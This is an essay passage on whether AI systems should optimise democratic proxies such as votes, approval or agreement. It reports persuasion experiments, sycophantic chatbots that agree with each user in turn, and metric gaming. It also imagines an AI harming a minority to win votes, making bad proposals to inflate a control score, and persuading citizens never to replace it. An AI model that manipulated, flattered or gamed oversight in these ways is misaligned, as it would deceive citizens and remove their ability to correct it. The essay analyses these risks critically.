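On the first day, choosing the more popular plan helps people. After a month, approval has doubled but the benefit has halved. The minister couldn't tell from the approval figures alone that the benefit was falling, because approval rises throughout the month.

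*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a hard search still finds good plans if exceptionally beneficial plans are more common than exceptionally misleading ones. If misleading plans are more common, the highest-scoring plans are mostly ones that owe their scores to error. Searching further then becomes useless and, in bad cases, harmful.

They propose limiting optimisation, for example by stopping the search early. In the table, stopping after a day would be ideal. They acknowledge that nobody can find the right stopping point in advance. Doing so would require measuring the real benefit, which would make the proxy unnecessary. They also argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but the mathematics they cite covers only particular families of probability distributions. In El and Zou's social media task, training for engagement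 nearly tripled Qwen's disinformation but reduced Llama's, so optimising for a proxy doesn't always cause harm.

Another remedy is to keep preferences out of the training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that a system should learn only to predict what will happen, and that people should apply their preferences to the predictions afterwards. Take an AI tool that estimates a patient's chance of having a tumour. Doctors should recall the patient when that chance is at least

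*cost of a false alarm* / (*cost of a false alarm* + *cost of a missed tumour*).

If citizens consider a missed tumour nine times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold is 10 per cent. If they later decide it is only three times as bad, the threshold can rise to 25 per cent without retraining the tool. A tool trained with the original preference built in might have stopped distinguishing patients with a 15 per cent risk from those with a 30 per cent risk, and no later adjustment could recover that distinction.

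This fits the division between ends and means well. But Gans's result requires people to apply the right decision rule to the predictions, and he shows that building preferences into the AI can be better when people find this too demanding. People can manage one threshold, but a public AI programme might come with predictions about hundreds of effects. A minister who asked another AI to pick the most popular combination would face the original problem again.

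### Changing the voter instead of the policy

An AI trained to win votes can raise its score by serving the preferences people already have or by changing those preferences to suit what it offers. Of the 100 citizens choosing how to spend the AI money, 45 want consumer services and 55 want medicine. An AI with a plan for services can win by switching to medicine or by persuading 6 of the 55 that they want services.

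Recent experiments make the second strategy look feasible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a human or an AI, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win £1,000. Compared with a chat about something non-political, they moved people by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved people by about 13.

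Of the people who first opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. If the 55 medicine supporters changed their minds at the AI's rate, about 26 would switch sides. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers.

Two studies published in 2025 suggest what this could mean for elections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, chatbots that argued for a candidate moved opposing voters by about 10 points out of 100 in Canada and Poland, and by about 4 at most in the United States. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased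 persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. Both studies measured effects on real people, so they are better evidence for El and Zou's worry than the simulated voters El and Zou used.

All these conversations were one-sided, and the participants had agreed to have them. In a real campaign, the other side would have an AI too, and most people would ignore both. The researchers had also told the AI systems to persuade. Nobody has shown that a system rewarded with real votes would learn to persuade without being told to. However, El and Zou's models did learn to write more persuasive messages when simulated votes were the only reward.

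Changing someone's mind isn't wrong in itself. A medicine supporter who learns that a charity has already paid for the new stroke unit has a good reason to switch. But the vote count would be the same if she had switched because of an invented statistic.

One possible remedy is to limit the AI to human speed and length. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested these limits, the AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. That would make a single conversation fairer, but a slowed AI can still talk to a million voters at once, far more than a thousand debaters can.

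Developers could also score a system on preferences that people recorded before they talked to it. Changing their minds would then not raise its score, but if a citizen learned something new and changed her opinion, the system would still be scored on her old one. Companies can also refuse to train models for campaigns. OpenAI's automatic checks rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election material. But anyone can download an open model, such as the two in their main experiments, and train it without permission.

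### Changing who counts

People can influence an AI that follows society's values without altering the AI itself, by manipulating how those values are determined. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examines how people could abuse each of his three decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. Designers could give standing only to their allies, write loaded questions, or draw groups the way politicians draw unfair electoral districts. Outsiders could hack the count, deceive the designers, or tell their opponents the wrong day to vote.

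If AI systems ever qualify as voters, standing is the easiest target, because owners can copy their systems. The 45 services supporters would need only 11 copies to beat the 55 medicine supporters. People can already do something similar by adding fake participants to an online consultation.

Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people may also try to sway a rule if they know their behaviour will train it. Rich players in the investment game could agree to stop contributing in the pilot games whenever a rule paid them less than they wanted. The imitations would learn this habit, and the AI would learn to pay rich players more. These players would lose some money during the pilot, but the rule favouring them might last for years.

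Checking identities, publishing the questions and testing the system for weaknesses would all help, but designers must also decide which kinds of influence to block. Baum's definition of manipulating society's values is broad enough to include a philosophy course as well as a propaganda campaign, and few people would want to ban the course. He argues that the standard for separating acceptable influence from unacceptable influence can't come from society's combined values, because that standard helps determine what those values are.

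His most extreme example shows why. Suppose a country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival country kills that country's people. The AI would then follow the attackers' values, and nothing in a rule that counts everyone alive forbids this. The designers need a principle that doesn't come from the count, such as a ban on gaining influence by force. But somebody has to choose that principle, and they can't justify the choice by saying that society's combined values required it. Existing law can settle many cases, but it offers little protection in a country where the government rigs its own elections.

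### Taking from people whose votes are already lost

An AI can also win votes without deceiving anyone, by taking from a minority to benefit the majority. The formula for the simulated votes in Democratic AI shows how the reward can encourage this. Suppose two players start each round with the same number of coins. One is already doing badly under the AI's rule, with *d* at −2, so she has only a 6 per cent chance of voting for it. The other is undecided, with *d* at 0.

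If the AI takes enough coins from the first player to lower her *d* to −4, her chance of voting for the rule falls to less than 1 per cent, a loss of about 0.05 votes. If it gives those coins to the undecided player, that player's chance rises from 50 to 94 per cent, a gain of 0.44 votes. The AI loses almost nothing by taking coins from someone who already opposes the rule, unless she can respond by withholding her contributions, as the rich players did.

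The same thing can happen on a larger scale. Suppose one plan for the AI programme gives each of the 100 citizens a benefit worth 5 euros. Another gives 60 of them 10 euros each and costs each of the other 40 50 euros, perhaps because it closes their local clinic. The second plan wins by 60 votes to 40, although it leaves the country 1,400 euros worse off and the first would have left it 500 euros better off. Human politicians propose plans like this too, but a machine could search through far more ways of dividing the public, and it would not count the harm to the minority against a plan unless somebody had trained it to.

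Koster and colleagues suggest adding a term to the AI's objective to protect minorities, much as laws do. For example, the AI could maximise

*votes* − *weight* × *largest loss to any one person*.

With a weight of 0.2 votes per euro, the plan that closes the clinic scores 60 − 10 = 50 and still beats the other plan's 40. With a weight of 0.5, it scores 60 − 25 = 35 and loses. The weight therefore determines which plan wins, and a vote is a poor way to set it because the 60 people who gain from the plan have an incentive to choose a low one.

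A fixed limit would be firmer, since no number of votes could override it. The designers could rule out any plan that leaves a citizen without a clinic within reach. But they would have to think of each protected interest in advance, and the AI would still gain votes by shifting harm onto the interests they had forgotten.

Tacchetti and colleagues also suggest choosing participants more carefully, using better voting rules, and letting people deliberate before they vote. They accept that a system trained on votes captures only a limited part of democracy, which bears on whether democracy can be an objective at all. Deliberation might help the 40 citizens more than a better formula would. They could tell the other 60 what losing the clinic would mean, and some might decide that 10 euros wasn't worth it.

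## Is democracy a goal to maximise or a way of deciding?

An AI trained to win votes still needs people to cast them. But in Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955), the computer that runs American elections questions only one citizen, calculates from his answers how everyone else would have voted, and announces the winners.

A hypothetical machine predicts, without asking citizens anything and without ever making a mistake, how the majority would vote on every public question. It puts the result into effect the same day, and nobody votes again. If 55 of 100 citizens would vote to spend the AI money on medicine and 45 on consumer services, the money goes to medicine. Unlike an agent that votes for one citizen, this machine has no owner who can overrule it.

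Someone could argue that it would be more democratic than any election:

1. Democracy is valuable because it makes policy match what citizens want.
2. The machine would make policy match what citizens want better than elections do.
3. Whatever does better at the thing that makes democracy valuable is more democratic.

If all three premises are true, a democrat should want the machine.

### Would policy match what people want?

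The second premise looks the safest, because the thought experiment assumes perfect accuracy and election results are often a poor match for what citizens want. When the 100 citizens voted in five districts, services won by three seats to two. Lechterman discusses Jamie Susskind's related idea of "data democracy", which would infer what people want from their travel, purchases and even metabolic rates. Lechterman objects that impulse buying and doom-scrolling may reveal our vices better than our values. This objection doesn't apply to the perfect predictor, because it predicts votes and doesn't use clicks.

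But majority verdicts can't always be combined into one policy. One majority may want lower taxes, another more spending, and a third no new borrowing. Legislators who face these demands have to decide which majority to disappoint, and they can lose their seats for it. The machine would need a rule for choosing which verdict to drop, and its designers would have to supply it. When majority preferences form a cycle, there is no overall majority verdict to predict.

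Predictions can also change what they predict. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AI as if the world would not react to it. One of its examples is an election forecast that leads more of the underdog's supporters to vote.

In some cases, more than one forecast would come true. Suppose that in another country of 100 people, 40 firmly want medicine, 35 firmly want services, and 25 like to be on the winning side. Medicine wins by 65 to 35 if the published forecast is a win for medicine, and services win by 60 to 40 if the forecast is a win for services. Both forecasts would be perfectly accurate, so accuracy is no guide to which one to publish, yet that choice decides the policy. The forecasts could be kept secret to avoid this, but then nobody could check them.

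Over the years, the machine would also change the public whose votes it predicts. The sociologists Andrew Perrin and Katherine McFarland argued in 2011 that the techniques we use to represent a public help to shape it. The philosopher John Dewey thought a public forms when people notice that they share a problem and organise to deal with it. Elections give them a reason to do that. People who live near a clinic threatened with closure, for example, find one another, question the candidates and work out what they would accept. A machine that predicts each person's vote separately gives them no reason to meet. Its predictions would still be correct, but people would have formed their views without discussing them with one another.

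This weakens the second premise, because "what citizens want" partly depends on how the country finds out. It isn't a reason to look for a neutral instrument, since opinion polls and elections shape the public too.

### What is democracy good for?

A theorem by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor supports the first premise. If each person is equally likely to want either answer to every yes-or-no question, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting what she wants. Among three voters with independent wishes, each loses only when both the others oppose her, so she gets her way 75 per cent of the time.

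The advantage shrinks quickly as the electorate grows. With 101 voters she gets her way about 54 per cent of the time, and with a million about 50.04 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Real opinions come in blocs, so these figures don't describe an actual country. Still, people in large countries have fought for the vote, which suggests they value it for more than a better chance of getting their way.

 

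An *instrumentalist* judges a political system by its results alone. Richard Arneson defends this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he argues that political power is always power over other people and can be justified only by protecting those people's rights or interests, so nobody has a claim to a share of it for its own sake.

Amartya Sen observed that no independent country with a democratic government and a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine. Politicians who must win elections have a reason to respond when newspapers report hunger. The machine does not face elections, and it would send food to a starving province only if the majority would vote to do so.

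An instrumentalist therefore has little reason to stop at the perfect predictor. If 60 of 100 citizens would vote for a plan that closes the clinic the other 40 use, the predictor closes it. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", which rules by its own judgement of justice and the common good and treats people's preferences as one kind of evidence. He argues that if such a machine reliably governed better than people do, a consistent instrumentalist would have a moral obligation to hand over power. The instrumentalist could still refuse for now, because nobody knows how to test a machine's judgement of justice without relying on somebody else's judgement, but she would have no objection in principle.

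Other philosophers value democracy for the equal standing it gives people. Thomas Christiano observes that we are all biased toward our own interests and bad at understanding other people's. People also have an interest in seeing that others treat them as equals. He argues that when people disagree about how to live together, giving everyone an equal say is the only way to make that equal treatment visible. The predictor may weigh everyone equally, but a citizen can't see it do so. Rival parties can watch people count ballots, but almost nobody could check a model that simulates the whole country, and everyone else would have to trust those who could.

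In Niko Kolodny's version, people with more power than others to decide how the state uses force are, in that respect, their superiors, and democracy prevents this. Lechterman replies that a machine might not violate social equality, because it doesn't live among us or expect privileges. But some people would maintain the machine, and they would have the kind of power Kolodny worries about. If nobody could alter it, citizens would be equal only because none of them had any power. This arrangement would also lack what Lazar and Manuali call authorisation. Officials always have more influence than other people, but a vote authorises their power through a procedure in which everyone has the same part, and no such procedure authorises the machine's decisions.

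A third group of philosophers thinks democracies make better decisions because they pool what people know. Hélène Landemore relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a random group of varied problem-solvers typically does better than a group of the best individual ones. Critics dispute both the theorem and her use of it. Even if she is right, a machine that copies the majority's verdict makes decisions no better than the majority's. Its decisions may get worse over time, because citizens who never vote have less reason to learn about issues such as hospitals or to listen to opponents.

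David Estlund adds a requirement of fairness. He points out that a coin toss is also fair, so a procedure must do better than chance to have authority. Its justification must also be acceptable to all reasonable citizens. The predictor would probably do better than chance, but it would fail the test of acceptability if a citizen could reasonably refuse to obey a forecast, and many people would say she could.

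The third premise has a simpler fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy as a method of making collective decisions in which the participants are equal at some essential stage. Nobody participates in the predictor's decisions, so by this definition it isn't democratic, however good its results are. It could still be better than democracy, but its supporters would then have to argue openly for replacing democracy, rather than present the predictor as a form of it.

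### Democracy as a score

Perhaps the designers just chose the wrong objective. They could tell the machine to maximise democracy itself, but for that they would need a number, and a machine could raise any of the obvious ones while citizens lost control:

| Score | A way to raise it | What citizens lose |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | Fine people who stay at home and allow one candidate per seat | The choice |
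| Agreement | Tell each citizen that the plan is what she wanted | The knowledge that others object |
| Approval | Silence critics before the survey | The facts that might make them disapprove |
| Expert index | Keep elections clean but move decisions to bodies the index doesn't cover | Power over those decisions |

Turnout alone doesn't show whether voters can remove their government. North Korea reported a turnout of 99.99 per cent in 2019, in an election with one approved candidate for each seat. Australia also makes people vote, by fining those who don't, but its voters can throw the government out.

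The method the table gives for agreement is close to something chatbots already do. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a system can seem to represent many views across a population while agreeing with each user in turn. In small tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since replaced by newer models, they found that the systems moved towards the user's view on contested questions of value and seldom had a principled reason for doing so. A ministry's chatbot that behaved like this could tell medicine's supporters that the budget favours hospitals and tell the others that it favours shops. A survey would then find near-perfect agreement about the budget, even though the budget had not settled their disagreement.

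Approval ratings are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, like other proxies. They also measure how content people are with a leader, not whether they could remove him. Polls in 2025 put approval of El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, above 80 per cent. That year the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Many Salvadorans may have wanted this, but if they change their minds, whether they can still vote him out will matter more to them than how popular he once was.

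Expert indices are harder to game because they cover several things at once, but averaging can hide a sharp fall in one of them. Suppose an index averages five ratings from 0 to 1, for elections, voting rights, the press, elected officials and the freedom to form parties. A country with 0.8 on each scores 0.8. If it raises the first four to 1 and cuts the freedom to form parties to 0.2, its score rises to 0.84. If the ratings were multiplied instead, its score would fall from 0.33 to 0.2. V-Dem, a research project that collects ratings from thousands of experts, combines averaging and multiplication in its main index of electoral democracy.

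Neither formula's result would change if the government kept its elections clean but handed the AI programme to a private operator for thirty years. That gap is acceptable in V-Dem, which is meant to describe countries, but it becomes a problem when a machine has an incentive to look for whatever the experts don't rate.

The designers could try to score citizens' control directly, for example by counting how often citizens overrule the machine. The machine could then raise its score by deliberately making bad proposals for citizens to vote down.

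### Two questions no vote can settle

Before the AI can predict what the majority wants, someone has to specify which group of people to count. This is the first of Baum's three decisions, and a vote can't settle it because holding one requires already having decided who can vote.

Suppose 20 of the 100 citizens live in a valley where the government wants to build a data centre. The valley would vote against it by 15 to 5, while the country as a whole would vote for it by 70 to 30. Voting on who should decide doesn't help, because the valley would vote to decide locally and the country would vote to decide nationally. Even perfect predictions of all these votes would not determine which result should count.

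*Democracy*, in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics, separates three disputes about who should take part: which members of a political unit may do so, whether outsiders sometimes may too, and where the unit's boundaries should lie. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political theorist Robert Goodin examined a natural answer, which is to include everyone the decision affects. Who is affected depends on what the group decides, and even on which proposals it considers, so we would need to know the outcome before we could identify the voters. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

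Some electorates are still better than others. People who must obey a law have a stronger claim to vote on it than people who just find it interesting, and excluded groups have often won the vote by making that argument. But it is an argument about what people owe one another, and counting preferences can't replace it.

Choosing a counting rule raises the same difficulty. Suppose 60 citizens want a simple majority to decide everything and 40 want a two-thirds rule. If the country already uses simple majority, it will keep it, but if it has a two-thirds rule, 60 votes are too few to change it. The existing rule stays in either case, so we can't choose between them from the citizens' preferences alone. A vote on how to choose between the rules would need a rule of its own, and so on.

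Countries escape the regress by starting with the electorate and rule they inherit, and later changing them for reasons that people can argue about. An arbitrary starting point matters much less if they can revisit it, and a machine with a fixed objective might prevent that.

### Keeping the argument open

Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist, thinks disagreement is permanent and democracy should make it safe. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she describes democratic opponents as adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She argues that any consensus leaves some people out, and that they must be able to challenge it.

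Trivedi and colleagues apply her argument to AI. Every objective favours some values over others, so writing one into a machine settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. They also argue that courts and legislatures do more than produce outcomes, because open procedures let people bring information that only they have, contest a decision and demand reasons for it. On their view, these requirements limit which solutions are acceptable, however efficient the machine is.

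An instrumentalist would reply that they have assumed the point in dispute. If using a machine to end hunger meant giving up some hearings, she would want to weigh one against the other. But she should accept the argument's practical side. Adam Przeworski observed in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that losers put up with defeat because they have a chance of winning later. The 45 people who wanted consumer services can recruit six more before the next election. If they believed the decision was final, they would have more reason to sabotage it.

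The perfect predictor seems to meet this objection, because its objective is whatever the majority wants today, rather than medicine or services. If six people change their minds, it moves the money. A majority that wanted elections back would get them back, so on this view citizens never lose control.

Even so, the machine has closed some disagreements. Only a majority can reopen the question of whether the majority ought to prevail on this issue, or whether the people in the valley should count for more. The promise to restore elections is also least reliable when people need it most. If the machine developed a fault, or someone tampered with it, it might wrongly classify everyone as content. An election can show a government that it has misjudged the public, but here the only evidence of what the public wanted would come from the faulty machine.

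### The case for writing the objective down

Defenders of optimisation can fairly point out that existing institutions also pursue objectives, usually without stating them. A party that wants to win the most seats will spend its money in close districts and neglect its safest supporters, though no citizen chose that as a national priority. Similarly, reward models combine raters' preferences using something close to the Borda count, though few raters would know this.

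People can criticise a written objective line by line. If the formula gives a year of life in the valley half the weight of a year in the capital, a journalist can report the weighting and a legislature can change it. Lazar and Manuali draw a similar contrast between two ways for a computer to combine preferences. Anyone can rerun an explicit voting rule and see how the ballots produced the result. If a language model generates a statement of what the group wants, the losing side can't inspect the steps, and a second run may give a different answer.

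This is a strong case for publishing objectives, and it answers part of Mouffe's worry. A law also settles a disagreement for the time being, and nobody thinks countries should stop passing laws. But a published objective helps only if the machine pursues it. A trained system can learn to do something slightly different from what its designers wrote, so inspectors would have to check its behaviour as well as its formula. Somebody must also have the power to amend the objective, and nobody would have it if the machine had replaced the legislature.

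### Rights, and the power to change course

A middle position lets a machine optimise within limits. It would look for the plan with the highest score among those that

- violate no protected right, and
- leave citizens able to change the score.

The limits can come from within democracy. Christiano argues that if equal standing justifies majority rule, a majority can't use that rule to take away some people's vote or basic freedoms. Lazar and Manuali think a procedure for settling competing interests should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. In their view, majority voting with constitutional protection for rights and persistent minorities meets this standard, but language models don't.

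The two limits need different levels of protection. It makes sense to let a simple majority change the objective, because under a two-thirds rule 34 of 100 citizens could keep an objective that the other 66 reject. Changing the list of rights should require much more than a simple majority, because otherwise 51 citizens could take the vote from the other 49.

Even under this arrangement, strong protection also preserves the founders' mistakes. Under the US Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, so Wyoming will probably keep as many senators as California. Protection is easier to justify for the rights people need to reopen a question, such as voting, speaking and organising, than for the outcomes one generation happened to prefer.

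The power to change course also has to work in practice. Citizens could vote on the machine's objective every four years, with people counting the ballots. The machine should take no part in the campaign, since it could otherwise persuade citizens never to use their right to replace it. The country would also need people who can do the work without the machine. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who lose the ability to read scans unaided after years of relying on AI. If a medical programme had that effect, citizens could vote to switch the system off but have no one able to do its job.

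Rights matter most to people who would lose every vote. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley contrasts a pluralist democracy, which lets people with very different beliefs live together, with a homogenising one, which finds out what the majority believes and imposes it on everyone. His example is a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If residents vote on everything that gets built, the Muslims will probably never get a mosque. The perfect predictor would refuse permission at once, and the Muslims would be worse off the more closely it matched the majority's wishes.

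A rule that treats all religions alike would help. The town could, for instance, limit the height of all buildings, including steeples. Majorities don't always accept such rules. In 2009, 57.5 per cent of Swiss voters approved a ban on building minarets that did not cover church towers.

Masley extends the worry to chatbots. He expects that models would become much more conservative if people voted on the models' values, and notes a poll in which more Americans had a favourable than an unfavourable view of Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president. He admits that some respondents may not have known who Davis was. The poll is also weak evidence of how people would vote on a model's values, because they may want it to be impartial, as participants in Anthropic's constitution experiment did.

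Masley proposes that communities with different beliefs have their own AI models, none of which claims to speak for everyone. This works for chatbots because one person's choice need not bind another. But separate models can't settle how to divide a single public budget between medicine, jobs and security, or protect a town from a weapon that someone builds with AI elsewhere. Masley wants democratic control over dangers of that kind. For decisions that bind everybody, the minority needs rights that the majority can't vote away and a real chance to win the next vote.
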